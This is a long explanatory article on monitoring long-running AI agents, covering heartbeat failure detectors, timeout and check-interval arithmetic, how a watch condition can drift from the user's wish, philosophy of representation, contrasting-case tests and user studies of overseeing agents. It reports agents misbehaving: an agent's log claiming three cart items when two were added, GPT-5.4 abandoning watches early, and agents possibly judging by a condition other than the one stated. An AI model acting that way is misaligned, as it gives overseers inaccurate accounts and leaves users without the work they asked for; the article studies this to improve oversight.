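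Completeness limits misses and accuracy limits false alarms. Either is easy to achieve alone. A detector that suspects every process is complete, and one that suspects none is accurate, but neither detector tells a person which processes have crashed. Completeness also sets no deadline, so a detector that reports a crash a year later can still satisfy it.

No detector that relies on messages alone can have both strong properties if message delays have no upper limit. Suppose an agent crashes at noon and its heartbeats stop arriving. Completeness requires the detector to suspect it at some point, say at 12:05. Now suppose the agent is healthy, but the network holds back every heartbeat sent after noon until 12:06. Up to 12:05 the detector has received the same messages as in the first case, so it suspects a healthy agent. A longer timeout doesn't help, because the network could hold the heartbeats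 back for even longer.

If delays had a known limit of five seconds, a detector could wait until five seconds after the next heartbeat was due and never be wrong. Real networks and websites seldom guarantee such a limit, but they usually behave well enough for timeouts to be useful. A related theorem proves that computers cannot guarantee agreement on a decision if even one of them may crash. Harvard's *Failure detectors*, lecture notes from 2026, traces that result to a model in which computers have no clock and no randomness, whereas real computers have both.

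Chandra and Toueg also defined eventual accuracy, which allows false alarms as long as they eventually stop. A detector can aim for this by lengthening its timeout after each false alarm. If delays have a limit, even an unknown one, the timeout will eventually exceed it. However, a longer timeout makes the detector slower to notice a real crash.

Processes can provably reach agreement even with detectors that make infinitely many mistakes, provided that a majority of the processes keep working. The algorithms for this ensure that wrongly suspecting a process of having crashed does no harm. Agent software should do the same. If an observer wrongly decides that a slow agent has crashed and starts a second copy, both copies might buy tickets. It is safer for the observer to respond to a late heartbeat only by sending a message, or by shutting down the old copy before starting a new one.

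### Setting the timeout

Suppose an agent sends one heartbeat a minute and the network loses 1% of them, each independently of the others. An observer that raises the alarm after one missing beat will give about 14 false alarms a day, since there are 1,440 beats. If it waits for k missing beats in a row, the number of false alarms a day is approximately

1,440 × 0.01^k

Waiting for three missing beats in a row reduces this to 0.00144 false alarms a day, or about one in two years. But the observer then takes two to three minutes to notice a real crash, ignoring network delays, instead of at most one minute when it waits for a single missing beat. For someone watching for a concert sale, avoiding 14 false alarms a day is worth waiting two extra minutes.

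The two-year figure assumes that beats are lost independently, but real losses often come in bursts, for instance when a router restarts. Suppose the network still loses 1% of beats overall, but each lost beat has a 50% chance of being followed by another. About 7.2 bursts then begin each day, and a quarter of them last at least three beats.

| Missing beats before the alarm | False alarms, independent losses | False alarms, losses in bursts |
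|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 a day | 7 a day |
| 2 | 1 a week | 3.6 a day |
| 3 | 1 in about two years | 1.8 a day |

If the observer raises an alarm after three missing beats, the bursts cause more than a thousand times as many false alarms. To return to about one false alarm every two years, the observer would have to wait for 13 or 14 missing beats.

Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, showed how to choose a detector's settings based on what the user needs. They measured how long a detector takes to notice a crash, how often it gives a false alarm, and how long each false alarm lasts. The share of time a detector is right is not enough to judge it by. In one of their examples, two detectors are both right 75% of the time, but one makes four times as many mistakes, which matters if every mistake wakes someone up.

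A simple detector starts a new timer whenever a heartbeat arrives, so a late heartbeat also delays the next deadline. Chen and colleagues instead based each deadline on when the heartbeat is due to be sent. In their example, the network loses 1% of messages and the average delay is 0.02 seconds. The user wants to learn of a crash within 30 seconds and, on average, to have no more than one false alarm a month and have false alarms clear within a minute. To meet these requirements, their method sends a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and sets a deadline 20.03 seconds after each is due to be sent. A false alarm then occurs only if three heartbeats in a row are lost or late.

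Their calculation also assumes that messages are lost independently of one another, which they say holds in practice only if the heartbeats are far enough apart. *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts* (Sotoma and Madeira, 2003) replaces that assumption with a Markov chain model in which the chance of losing the next message depends on how many the network has just lost. In their simulations, the new method worked better than the original when losses came in bursts and about equally well when they didn't.

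### How often a person should look

Automatic checks miss some faults, such as an expired login that the software doesn't recognise, so a person has to find them. Checking more often takes more of the person's time but reduces how long a broken agent can go unnoticed.

Suppose a look costs c minutes and the person looks every T days. The looks then cost c/T minutes a day. The agent fails at a rate of λ per day, and each day of unnoticed failure costs d, measured in minutes of their own time that the person would give up to avoid it. A failure at a random moment goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, so failures cost about dλT/2 a day. The total daily cost is

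C(T) ≈ c/T + dλT/2

The derivative with respect to T is −c/T² + dλ/2. Setting it to zero gives the interval with the lowest cost:

T = √(2c/(λd))

If a look takes one minute, the agent fails once in 50 days on average (λ = 0.02), and each day of unnoticed failure wastes 25 minutes, then the best interval between looks is T = √(2/0.5) = 2 days. Looks then take half a minute a day on average, and unnoticed failures waste another half minute, for a total of one minute. Looking every day or every four days raises the total only to 1.25 minutes, so the interval need not be exact, but looking every hour would take 24 minutes a day.

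The hardest number to choose is d. If the tickets have an even chance of going on sale this week, the chance is about 9% a day. Setting d to 25 minutes a day therefore suits someone who would give up about four and a half hours to avoid missing the sale. If they value tickets for a reunion show equally, but the chance of a sale is only 1% a week, the formula gives an interval of about 16 days between checks.

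The formula assumes that λT is small, so that the agent is rarely broken for most of an interval. In the two-day example, λT is 0.04, and the approximation overstates the cost of failures by only about 1%. The formula also assumes that failures are equally likely at any time, that each day of unnoticed failure costs the same, and that the person repairs the agent as soon as they find a fault.

A stronger assumption is that a look always reveals a failure. If each look has only a 50% chance of revealing it, independently of earlier looks, a failure lasts 1.5T days on average instead of T/2. The best interval in the example then falls from 2 days to about 28 hours. But if the person looks only at a status line that still reads "active" after a login expires, they could miss the failure every time, and looking more often would not help.

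Heartbeats can reduce how often a person needs to check the agent. If they catch three quarters of all failures, λ for the rest falls to 0.005, and the best interval between checks doubles to four days.

### Heartbeats and reopened runs in recent systems

Companies with many agents need to see quickly which ones are still reporting. *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026), a draft published in November, describes a platform for this. A program called a runner on each computer claims tasks from a central service and starts the agents. The runners send heartbeats, and a "fleet view" lists the runners by computer, with the time of each runner's last contact with the service.

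Hong treats a heartbeat as evidence only that the runner reported recently. Someone who wants to know whether the agent did its work needs other records, such as a receipt from the service the agent used. A task's status can also lag, and may still show "running" after the agent's software has reported the task complete, because the central service is waiting for the result file.

In AZOWL's own trials, for example, a runner using one version of the software claimed a task to read a list of a company's computers and other assets, but then recorded a model error and produced no receipt. A later version passed its checks of the runner's role and computer, but stopped before the model started because a credentials setting was missing. The next version completed the task and returned eight assets with a matching receipt. These trials cover one computer, and Hong did not measure how quickly the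 heartbeats reveal a failure.

An agent that stops too early needs a different remedy. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) built a monitor that can restart an agent after it has declared itself finished. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, they report that the most common stall was an agent that went idle because it treated its task as finished. An instruction in the agent's prompt can't solve this, because the agent takes no further turn to follow it in.

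Their monitor starts the agent and controls its terminal, so it can send new instructions at any time. It waits until a process has ended and the result files are present and no longer changing. A separate language model then judges whether the work meets a contract, which sets out what the agent may use, how to evaluate its results and when it may stop. If the work falls short, the monitor tells the agent to continue, even if the agent has already given its final report.

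Srinivasan and Paragiri tried this on agents that were improving a model of wildfires, and describe two runs in which the monitor kept the agent from stopping early. In one, the monitor made the agent test combinations it had not tried, but the agent still kept the original model. In the other, it did not let the agent stop at a result too close to the starting score to count as an improvement. They don't know how often the monitor changes an outcome. Some restarts also conflicted with the agent's own shutdown.

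A watch for concert tickets could use a simpler contract, under which the agent continues until the concert is over or it has evidence that tickets are on sale. Ordinary software can check the date and whether the next check is due, and restart the agent if it has gone idle. The software would need a language model only to judge the agent's claim that tickets are on sale.

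## Checking that the agent is looking for the right thing

Software that restarts an idle agent will do so even if the agent is watching for the wrong event. If the agent is waiting for tickets in the wrong city, every check can succeed and every heartbeat can arrive on time, and the user will still miss the sale.

### From the wish to the check

The target takes four forms on its way from the user's mind to the web page:

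| Form | Ticket example |
|---|---|
| What the user wants | Two tickets at the ordinary price for the concert in Leeds |
| What the user said | "Tell me when tickets for the spring tour go on sale" |
| The condition the agent wrote down | "Tickets for the spring tour are available" |
| The check the agent carries out | Open the band's tour page and look for the words "on sale" |

The user lives in Leeds and didn't think to mention it, so a sale in Manchester fits the request. The agent then turned "go on sale" into "are available", which also covers resale tickets at three times the price. The check looks for the words "on sale", which also appear on a page that reads "on sale soon".

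All three faults make the target too broad, so they cause false alarms, which the user can see. But a false alarm can still make the user miss the tickets. SentinelStep, for example, ends its monitoring step once it judges that the condition is met. A user who dismisses an alert about resale tickets and doesn't start a new watch has no agent watching on the day of the real sale.

A target that is too narrow causes misses instead. Some tasks in SentinelBench, the benchmark by Maldaner and colleagues, include a hint to prevent this, though few real users would know to give one. One task asks for an alert when anyone sends a new file, and warns that attachments aren't visible in the chat program's sidebar. An agent that watched only the sidebar would be checking for the right condition but would never report a file.

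The user can check whether the written condition matches what they want. Microsoft Research's SentinelStep, for example, shows the condition in a plan before the watch starts. However, a plan can't show whether the model will apply the condition as written.

### Conditions that are hard to write down

Maldaner and colleagues distinguish absolute conditions from relative ones. An agent can judge "the post has 100 likes" from a single screenshot. For "the post gets 100 more likes", it also needs a baseline, the number of likes at the start of the watch.

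It isn't always obvious what the baseline should contain. Suppose the user asks to hear when the band adds another date, and the tour page lists two. If the agent stores only the number of dates, and the band cancels one concert and adds a different one, the number is still two and the agent reports nothing. If it stores the list, it can detect the new date. Even then, the agent will miss a date that the band adds between the request and the first check, because that date will already be in the baseline.

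The agent can also disturb what it is counting. In one SentinelBench task, the user wants to know when three more chats have unread messages. An agent that opens a chat marks its messages as read, which lowers the count.

Maldaner and colleagues built a tool, wait_for, that automatically saves the page's text as a baseline when the agent calls it. Once a second, the tool compares the current text with the baseline and picks out the blocks that have changed. It drops any blocks that the language model has already checked and sends the rest to the model to check against the condition. A minimum gap between these checks limits how many a busy page can trigger. The tool also reloads the page after three minutes, and then at intervals of up to eight minutes, in case the page doesn't update by itself. When the time limit runs out, the model checks all the changes together.

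This design suits most conditions, but it could delay detection of some that are relative to a baseline. If three chats in separate parts of the page each receive one message, ten minutes apart, the model would apparently see the messages one at a time and could reject each as only one message. It would see all three together only at the time limit. If the agent calls the tool again after that, the tool saves a new baseline, so the agent has to remember the original number itself.

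A subjective condition depends on a judgement, such as which messages are urgent or which seats are good. SentinelBench mostly leaves these to future versions. In one of its tasks the agent has to find urgent messages, but the chat program labels them as urgent, so the agent only has to find the label.

Even conditions that sound objective can require judgement. Another task asked for an alert if anyone reported failures in a website's payment system, and the simulated messages included complaints about errors on the checkout page, which a broken payment system could have caused. Maldaner and colleagues considered this ambiguity outside the benchmark's scope and replaced the messages. A real inbox contains many such messages, so it would help if the agent listed doubtful cases for the user instead of silently rejecting them.

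Some conditions hold only briefly, as when a share price dips below $500 and recovers. An agent that polls can miss such an event between checks, and a poorly worded condition can make it miss the event even when there is a trace of it. Suppose the tour page reads "on sale soon" at 10:00 and "sold out" at 10:30. An agent waiting until "tickets are available" correctly finds the condition false both times and reports nothing. If the condition were "tickets are available, or have been since the last check", the agent would report the sale at 10:30. The user would be too late for those tickets but could start looking for returned ones.

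People also revise their conditions when they see results. After an alert about seats behind a pillar, the user may tell the agent to ignore seats with a restricted view. The written condition has to include this correction, and a reply in the chat doesn't show that it does. SentinelStep starts every check from the state it saved after the first one, so it could lose a correction the user typed later unless the software adds it.

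### What the frog's eye detects

An agent with a well-written condition may still respond to something that often accompanies a sale rather than to the sale itself. Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar problem, often using a frog as the example.

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded electrical signals from single fibres in frogs' optic nerves. They placed each frog in front of a metal hemisphere and used magnets to move objects across its inner surface. One group of fibres, the "convexity detectors", responded to small dark objects that moved into their part of the visual field. Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug* quotes the passage where Lettvin and colleagues say they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

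A frog will leap at any insect-sized object that moves like an insect, and it will starve if the food around it keeps still. The fibres in its optic nerve may detect flies and sometimes make mistakes, or they may detect small, dark, moving things, in which case they are correct when the frog snaps at a pellet.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the frog to attack theories that explain what a mental state is about by its evolutionary function. He argued that if nearly every small, dark, moving thing in the frog's pond is a fly, snapping at such things is as useful as snapping at flies. Evolution therefore can't determine whether the frog detects flies or small, dark, moving things.

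Fodor had already identified a problem with a simpler theory, in which a mental state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused the thought, so on the simple theory the thought means "cat or crumpled paper", and the person has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because every apparent error adds another "or" to the meaning. *Covariance II* pairs it with a second problem, that not every cat causes the thought "cat". The two problems resemble a detector's false alarms and misses, which are possible only if something other than the detector's own responses fixes its target.

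Fred Dretske argued that a detector represents what it has the function of indicating. Evolution or learning gave it that function, and it can fail to perform it. Dretske saw a difficulty with certain marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into the oxygen-free mud where they can live. Someone holding a bar magnet can lead them up to their death. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field, and either description seems to fit.

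Dretske then proposed that only a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing has a definite target, because no fixed list covers every cue it could use. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so there is a complete list. Dretske later stopped requiring this ability for representation in general, but the idea is still useful for monitoring agents. An agent that relies on a single phrase on a single page is in much the same position as the bacteria. If it also reads the official ticket seller's page, a misleading phrase on the band's page is less likely to fool it.

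Ruth Millikan focused on the consumer of a signal, meaning whoever or whatever uses it. *Teleosemantics* explains this with monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call means the situation in which that response helps the monkeys survive, which is the presence of a leopard, an eagle or a snake. In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey, and snapping feeds the frog only if food is there. On Millikan's theory, the signal therefore means frog food, and snapping at a pellet is a mistake. But Karen Neander argued that the signal means something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eye can't respond to nutritional value and so evolution can't have selected it for doing so.

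Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to illustrate his objection to Millikan's theory. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation allows some of them to see red. These kimu enjoy seeing red so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at red things, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it protects them from the snorf, so on Millikan's theory the new brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. Pietroski objected that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly go towards it.

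The flag shows that the kimu respond to red, but it doesn't refute Millikan, who can describe their walk towards it as a fatal mistake. Philosophers have not settled the matter. The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation in which three philosophers said that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem, while the blog's author thought the theories had made important progress.

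With a monitoring agent, it is much easier to say what the signal should mean, because the user is the consumer and can decide. An alert about resale tickets is an error because the user wanted tickets at the ordinary price. Evidence of what the agent actually responds to must still come from cases like the red flag, where either the target or its usual companion is present without the other.

### Why past successes don't settle the question

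Suppose the user has relied on the same agent for five earlier concerts. Each time, the official sale opened a few hours before resale listings appeared, so an agent waiting for official tickets and one waiting for tickets from any seller would have sent the same alerts at the same times. Before the sixth concert, the band's fan club holds a presale, and some members put their tickets up for resale a week before the official sale. Only the agent waiting for tickets from any seller sends an alert then, which is the first difference in the two agents' behavior.

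Bayes' rule shows why the five successes don't help. It can be written as

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the condition is right) / P(evidence if the condition is wrong)

If the right and wrong conditions lead to the same verdict in every case so far, those verdicts are equally probable under either condition and the odds don't change. A user who began with a 20% suspicion that the agent was looking for tickets from any seller should still have that suspicion at 20% after five or even five hundred correct alerts.

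A case that separates the two conditions can take a long time to appear. If each case independently has probability q of separating them, the probability that none of n cases does is (1 − q)^n. With q at 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of twenty concerts separates them, and it takes 59 concerts to bring that chance below 5%.

Some pairs of conditions necessarily apply to exactly the same cases, as in Fodor's example of triangular and trilateral (three-sided) figures. The difference between such conditions matters for a theory of meaning, but a user can ignore it, because two agents that each watched for one of them would always send the same alerts.

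### What a peek has to show

A peek is most useful if it lets the user check each step from what they wanted to the agent's latest verdict. The user therefore needs to see, in the agent's own words, the condition it is watching for. Many displays would probably repeat the user's request instead, which hides anything the agent added or left out.

The peek should show the agent's verdict and the reason for it, next to the time, source and screenshot of the last observation. "Not met" could mean that the page reads "on sale soon" or that the agent was looking at a login form, and the user can tell which from the reason.

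These items could all look right even if the agent would reject something the user wants. The peek should therefore include recent near misses, observations that resembled the target but were rejected by the agent. These are often the cases where the agent's condition differs from what the user meant, and the user doesn't have to search for them.

The wait_for tool already produces most of this information. It prompts the model for a reason with every verdict but passes only the final verdict's reason to the agent. If the software saved every rejected change with its reason, the user would have a list of near misses with little extra work. It would be better to have ordinary software choose what goes on the list, for instance every change that mentions the band, because an agent that misjudges what counts as a sale may also misjudge what comes close.

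Suppose the user in Leeds asked about "the spring tour", and the agent chose Manchester because it came first on the tour page. After a week, the user opens this display:

- Watching for: spring tour tickets
- Status: active
- Last check: 14:00, no tickets yet
- Next check: 14:30
- Checks this week: 336, none failed

The agent has been running properly and is about to make its next check, but nothing in the display mentions a city. A more informative display for the same agent would look like this:

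| Item | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Condition | "General-sale tickets for the Manchester concert are available from the official seller" |
| Last observation | The band's tour page, loaded at 14:00, with a screenshot |
| Last verdict | Not met, because the Manchester entry reads "on sale soon" |
| Rejected on Monday, 9:30 | "Manchester: resale from £140", because this is not the official seller |
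| Rejected on Tuesday, 10:00 | "All dates: fan club presale open", because this is not the general sale |
| Rejected on Wednesday, 10:00 | "Leeds: book now", because this is a different concert |
| Next check | 14:30 |

The user can see the wrong city in the first line. If they skim past it, they can still catch the mistake in Wednesday's entry, which shows that tickets for Leeds are already on sale. Tuesday's entry reveals a fault they might not have noticed by reading the condition. "General sale" sounds right, but this user belongs to the fan club and would have liked to hear about the presale. Monday's entry is reassuring because the agent rejected a resale ticket the user didn't want.

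The list can't include a sale on a page the agent never opened, so the user still has to consider whether the sale would appear on the band's tour page.

### Testing whether the stated condition drives the verdict

The more informative display still depends on what the agent wrote, and the agent could write down one condition but judge by another. For example, it might note the right condition but respond to any page with a large "buy" button.

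Maldaner and colleagues found a related gap. When they gave some agents a simple sleep tool, which pauses the agent for a chosen time, GPT-5.4 sometimes ended a watch while reporting that the event had not happened. In one task, it was supposed to wait until a colleague mentioned the user in a chat, but it quit and reported that it had found no such mention. Its reading of the condition and its judgment were both correct, but something else led it to stop. Premature endings were less common with wait_for, perhaps because that tool returns control only when the model answers yes or the time runs out.

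This example is about the decision to stop, so it doesn't show that the model judged the chats by a hidden condition. A person can test for a hidden condition with contrasting cases, which are inputs that differ in a single feature, chosen so that the stated condition and a rival explanation predict different verdicts.

Lettvin and colleagues tested the frog's convexity detectors by looking for the stimulus that produced the strongest response, and then for the feature of it that mattered. A dark square slightly wider than a fibre's field caused no response when it entered straight edge first, but a good response when it entered corner first. The fibre therefore wasn't responding to just any dark, moving shape.

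In another test, the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog and got no response. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, they got an excellent response. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the response disappeared. These comparisons showed that the object had to move relative to its background. The researchers could not have learned this by showing the frog more flies.

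A tester could do the same with the ticket agent. After correcting its condition to "official tickets for the Leeds concert are available", they would save a page that meets it and change one feature at a time.

| Change to the page | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| None | Met | The agent misses even a plain case |
| "On sale now" becomes "on sale soon" | Not met | It responds to the words "on sale" |
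| The official seller becomes a resale site | Not met | It accepts any seller |
| Leeds becomes Manchester | Not met | It ignores the city |
| "On sale now" becomes "book now" | Met | It depends on one phrase |
| The layout changes | Met | It depends on the page's appearance |

The tester should show the agent each page several times, since a language model may give different answers to the same input. If five features of a page can each take two values, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible pages, but changing one feature at a time requires only six. This can miss faults that appear only when changes are combined. For example, the agent might recognise "book now" in the old layout and "on sale now" in the new one, but fail to recognise "book now" in the new layout.

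Contrasting cases rule out only the rival explanations they test. If every test page lists the price in pounds, for example, the tester won't discover that the agent relies on the pound sign. The same problem arises when a detector inside an AI model tracks something that merely accompanies the property of interest. The near misses from ordinary use can suggest further tests. After seeing the rejected presale, the tester could add a page on which only fan club members can buy tickets.

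## What people notice when they watch or inspect an agent

A list of rejected pages can show that tickets for Leeds are already on sale, but it helps only if the user reads the relevant line and realises what it means. Researchers have tested how well people spot an agent's errors, mostly with agents that shop, answer questions or write code. None of these experiments used an agent that waits for an event, so their results apply to monitoring agents only by analogy.

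### Errors in plain view

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. All the participants worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents, so they probably found errors more easily than most users would.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that shows an agent's steps beside its live browser.

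| Task | Attempts that ended with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The figures leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults. They count the wrong results of the person and the agent together, so they don't measure how often people missed errors. The aquarium task gives a better idea of that rate. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

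The one wrong pizza order came from a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries. In its log, the agent reported adding three items to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. Magentic-UI displayed both the log and the browser, and the participant relied on the log, perhaps because it was easier to read.

People didn't always act on the problems they noticed. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to after missing something.

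### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter ways to present a trace:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short text with citations, in which the user can click on a phrase to see the supporting screenshots
- a checklist of the task's requirements, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made

Eight of the twelve participants had also taken part in the first study. This time the participants reviewed finished runs. The researchers asked them to imagine that they had given the agent a task, gone away and come back to its answer. They then judged whether the answer was correct, or could say they didn't have enough information to confirm it.

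| Design | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers match 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so only three judgements separate each design from the next. The researchers also used different tasks for each design, which may explain some of the difference.

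Even so, the numbers suggest that a person's approval can be weak evidence. Suppose that an agent is right half the time, and that everyone who failed to recognise a wrong answer accepted it. If someone approves an answer after looking at the flowchart, the probability that it is right is

0.92 / (0.92 + 0.61) = 60%

With the requirements and assumptions, it is 1 / (1 + 0.35) = 74%.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A reasonable process is poor evidence that the answer is right, because right and wrong answers often come from the same plan. Whether an agent reads the ticket status for the right night or the wrong one, it opens the venue's page, finds the concert and reads the status. The flowchart looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't help the user spot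 the mistake.

A flowchart can still help a user find steps that the agent left out, but not steps that it carried out badly. One participant recognised a wrong answer because the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which the task required. Similarly, a user might notice that a ticket agent's plan has no step for checking the seller.

Seeing evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others didn't open every screenshot, or thought they had checked thoroughly but had missed something.

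Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that the usual list of steps and summaries creates "an illusion of accountability". If the agent makes an error, a list detailed enough to include it is too long for most people to read, and a short summary may leave it out. Someone who approves the work after reading a summary that omits the error appears to have checked the work without having seen what was wrong.

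Participants ranked the checklist first on average for overall preference. One liked it because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two designs made the agent seem more confident than was justified. However, people found it hard to relate the checklist to what the agent had done, and they went back to the original trace more often with it than with the other designs. Those who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the full trace first, although it came last for overall preference.

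### A better display and more misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a full interface. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, half of which had wrong answers. They judged four runs with this interface and four with the original trace.

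| Measure | Original trace | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The letter g stands for Hedges' g, a measure of how large a difference is compared with the ordinary variation between results:

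g = J × (M₂ − M₁) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation (the typical distance of a result from the average), and J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. For the time to recognise a wrong answer, dividing the difference of −41.2 seconds by the standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

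The confidence interval for accuracy, meaning the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study doesn't establish whether the interface helps people judge answers. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. Both intervals also seem to treat every judgement as independent, although each person made several, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

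The difference in accuracy amounts to 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. If so, the new interface didn't help them catch more errors, and the gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

The green ticks may explain part of the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand to match the agent's reasoning, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly believed it had met it. A working product would have to produce the annotations automatically, which could add further errors, and nobody knows whether it would help people as much as the handmade version did.

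Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. In a display for a ticket agent, the easiest items to check would be the time of the last visit and the number of failed checks, but both could look fine even if the agent was watching the wrong city.

The second and third studies used finished runs, so they tested how people inspect a trace, not how they check on a running agent. Many participants in the third study redid the task in their own browser, which may have reduced any difference in results between the two displays. A user can also check a monitoring agent this way, by opening the venue's page. If the tickets are not on sale, this confirms the agent's latest verdict but doesn't show whether the agent would recognise a sale.

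### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied a minimal watch mode. They built 16 websites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates visitors, such as a pre-ticked box consenting to data sharing. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator, OpenAI's former browser agent, on the other eight.

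The participants watched recordings of Operator. They could pause a recording, approve what the agent was doing by letting the recording continue, or object by skipping it.

Across the 16 tasks, people avoided the dark pattern an average of 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 tasks, but in their detailed results avoidance rose in ten tasks, fell in two, and was 100% either way in the other four.

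| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings chosen in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Operator itself probably contributed to this result. In an earlier test without human oversight, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the five in the table. If it behaved similarly in the recordings, the result in those five tasks depended mainly on the person. In those tasks, people overseeing the agent avoided the pattern 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% when they worked alone.

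People often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping it protected them from manipulative patterns they hadn't recognised. They were slightly less aware of these patterns when they oversaw the agent, reporting that they noticed no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on the agent's path and overlooks the rest of the page. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent chose. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its browser, and thirteen had to guess why it had made a choice.

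Tunnelling could affect a peek just as easily. Someone who opens a ticket agent's live view sees the band's tour page and may check that the agent has read it correctly, but is less likely to wonder whether the tickets are on sale somewhere else.

### How closely people check agents at work

People in an experiment know they are supposed to look for errors, but in ordinary work they often don't look at all. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. They found that the developers rarely monitored an agent while it worked. Most never chose to look at its reasoning, and the few who did only skimmed it.

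Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to check afterwards. A monitoring task that lasts for weeks doesn't finish soon enough for people to check it this way.

The developers relied on shortcuts instead. They used the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done and treated an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. A monitoring agent normally runs for a long time, so a long run doesn't indicate trouble.

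People also give approval requests uneven attention. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve them by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee said they "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

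Attention to the trace also declined. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. About 32% said they step back once an agent has proved reliable. These answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the survey probably underestimates the share who have become less careful.

Confidence isn't a good guide to whether someone has checked properly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed them.

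Participants easily recognised the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 AI users, one recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article had prompted them to start verifying the AI's work again.

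A monitoring agent's misses are silent in the same way, so it helps to make as many faults as possible visible, for example by having the agent record "could not check" when it finds a login form.

### Fading attention, rare targets and complacency

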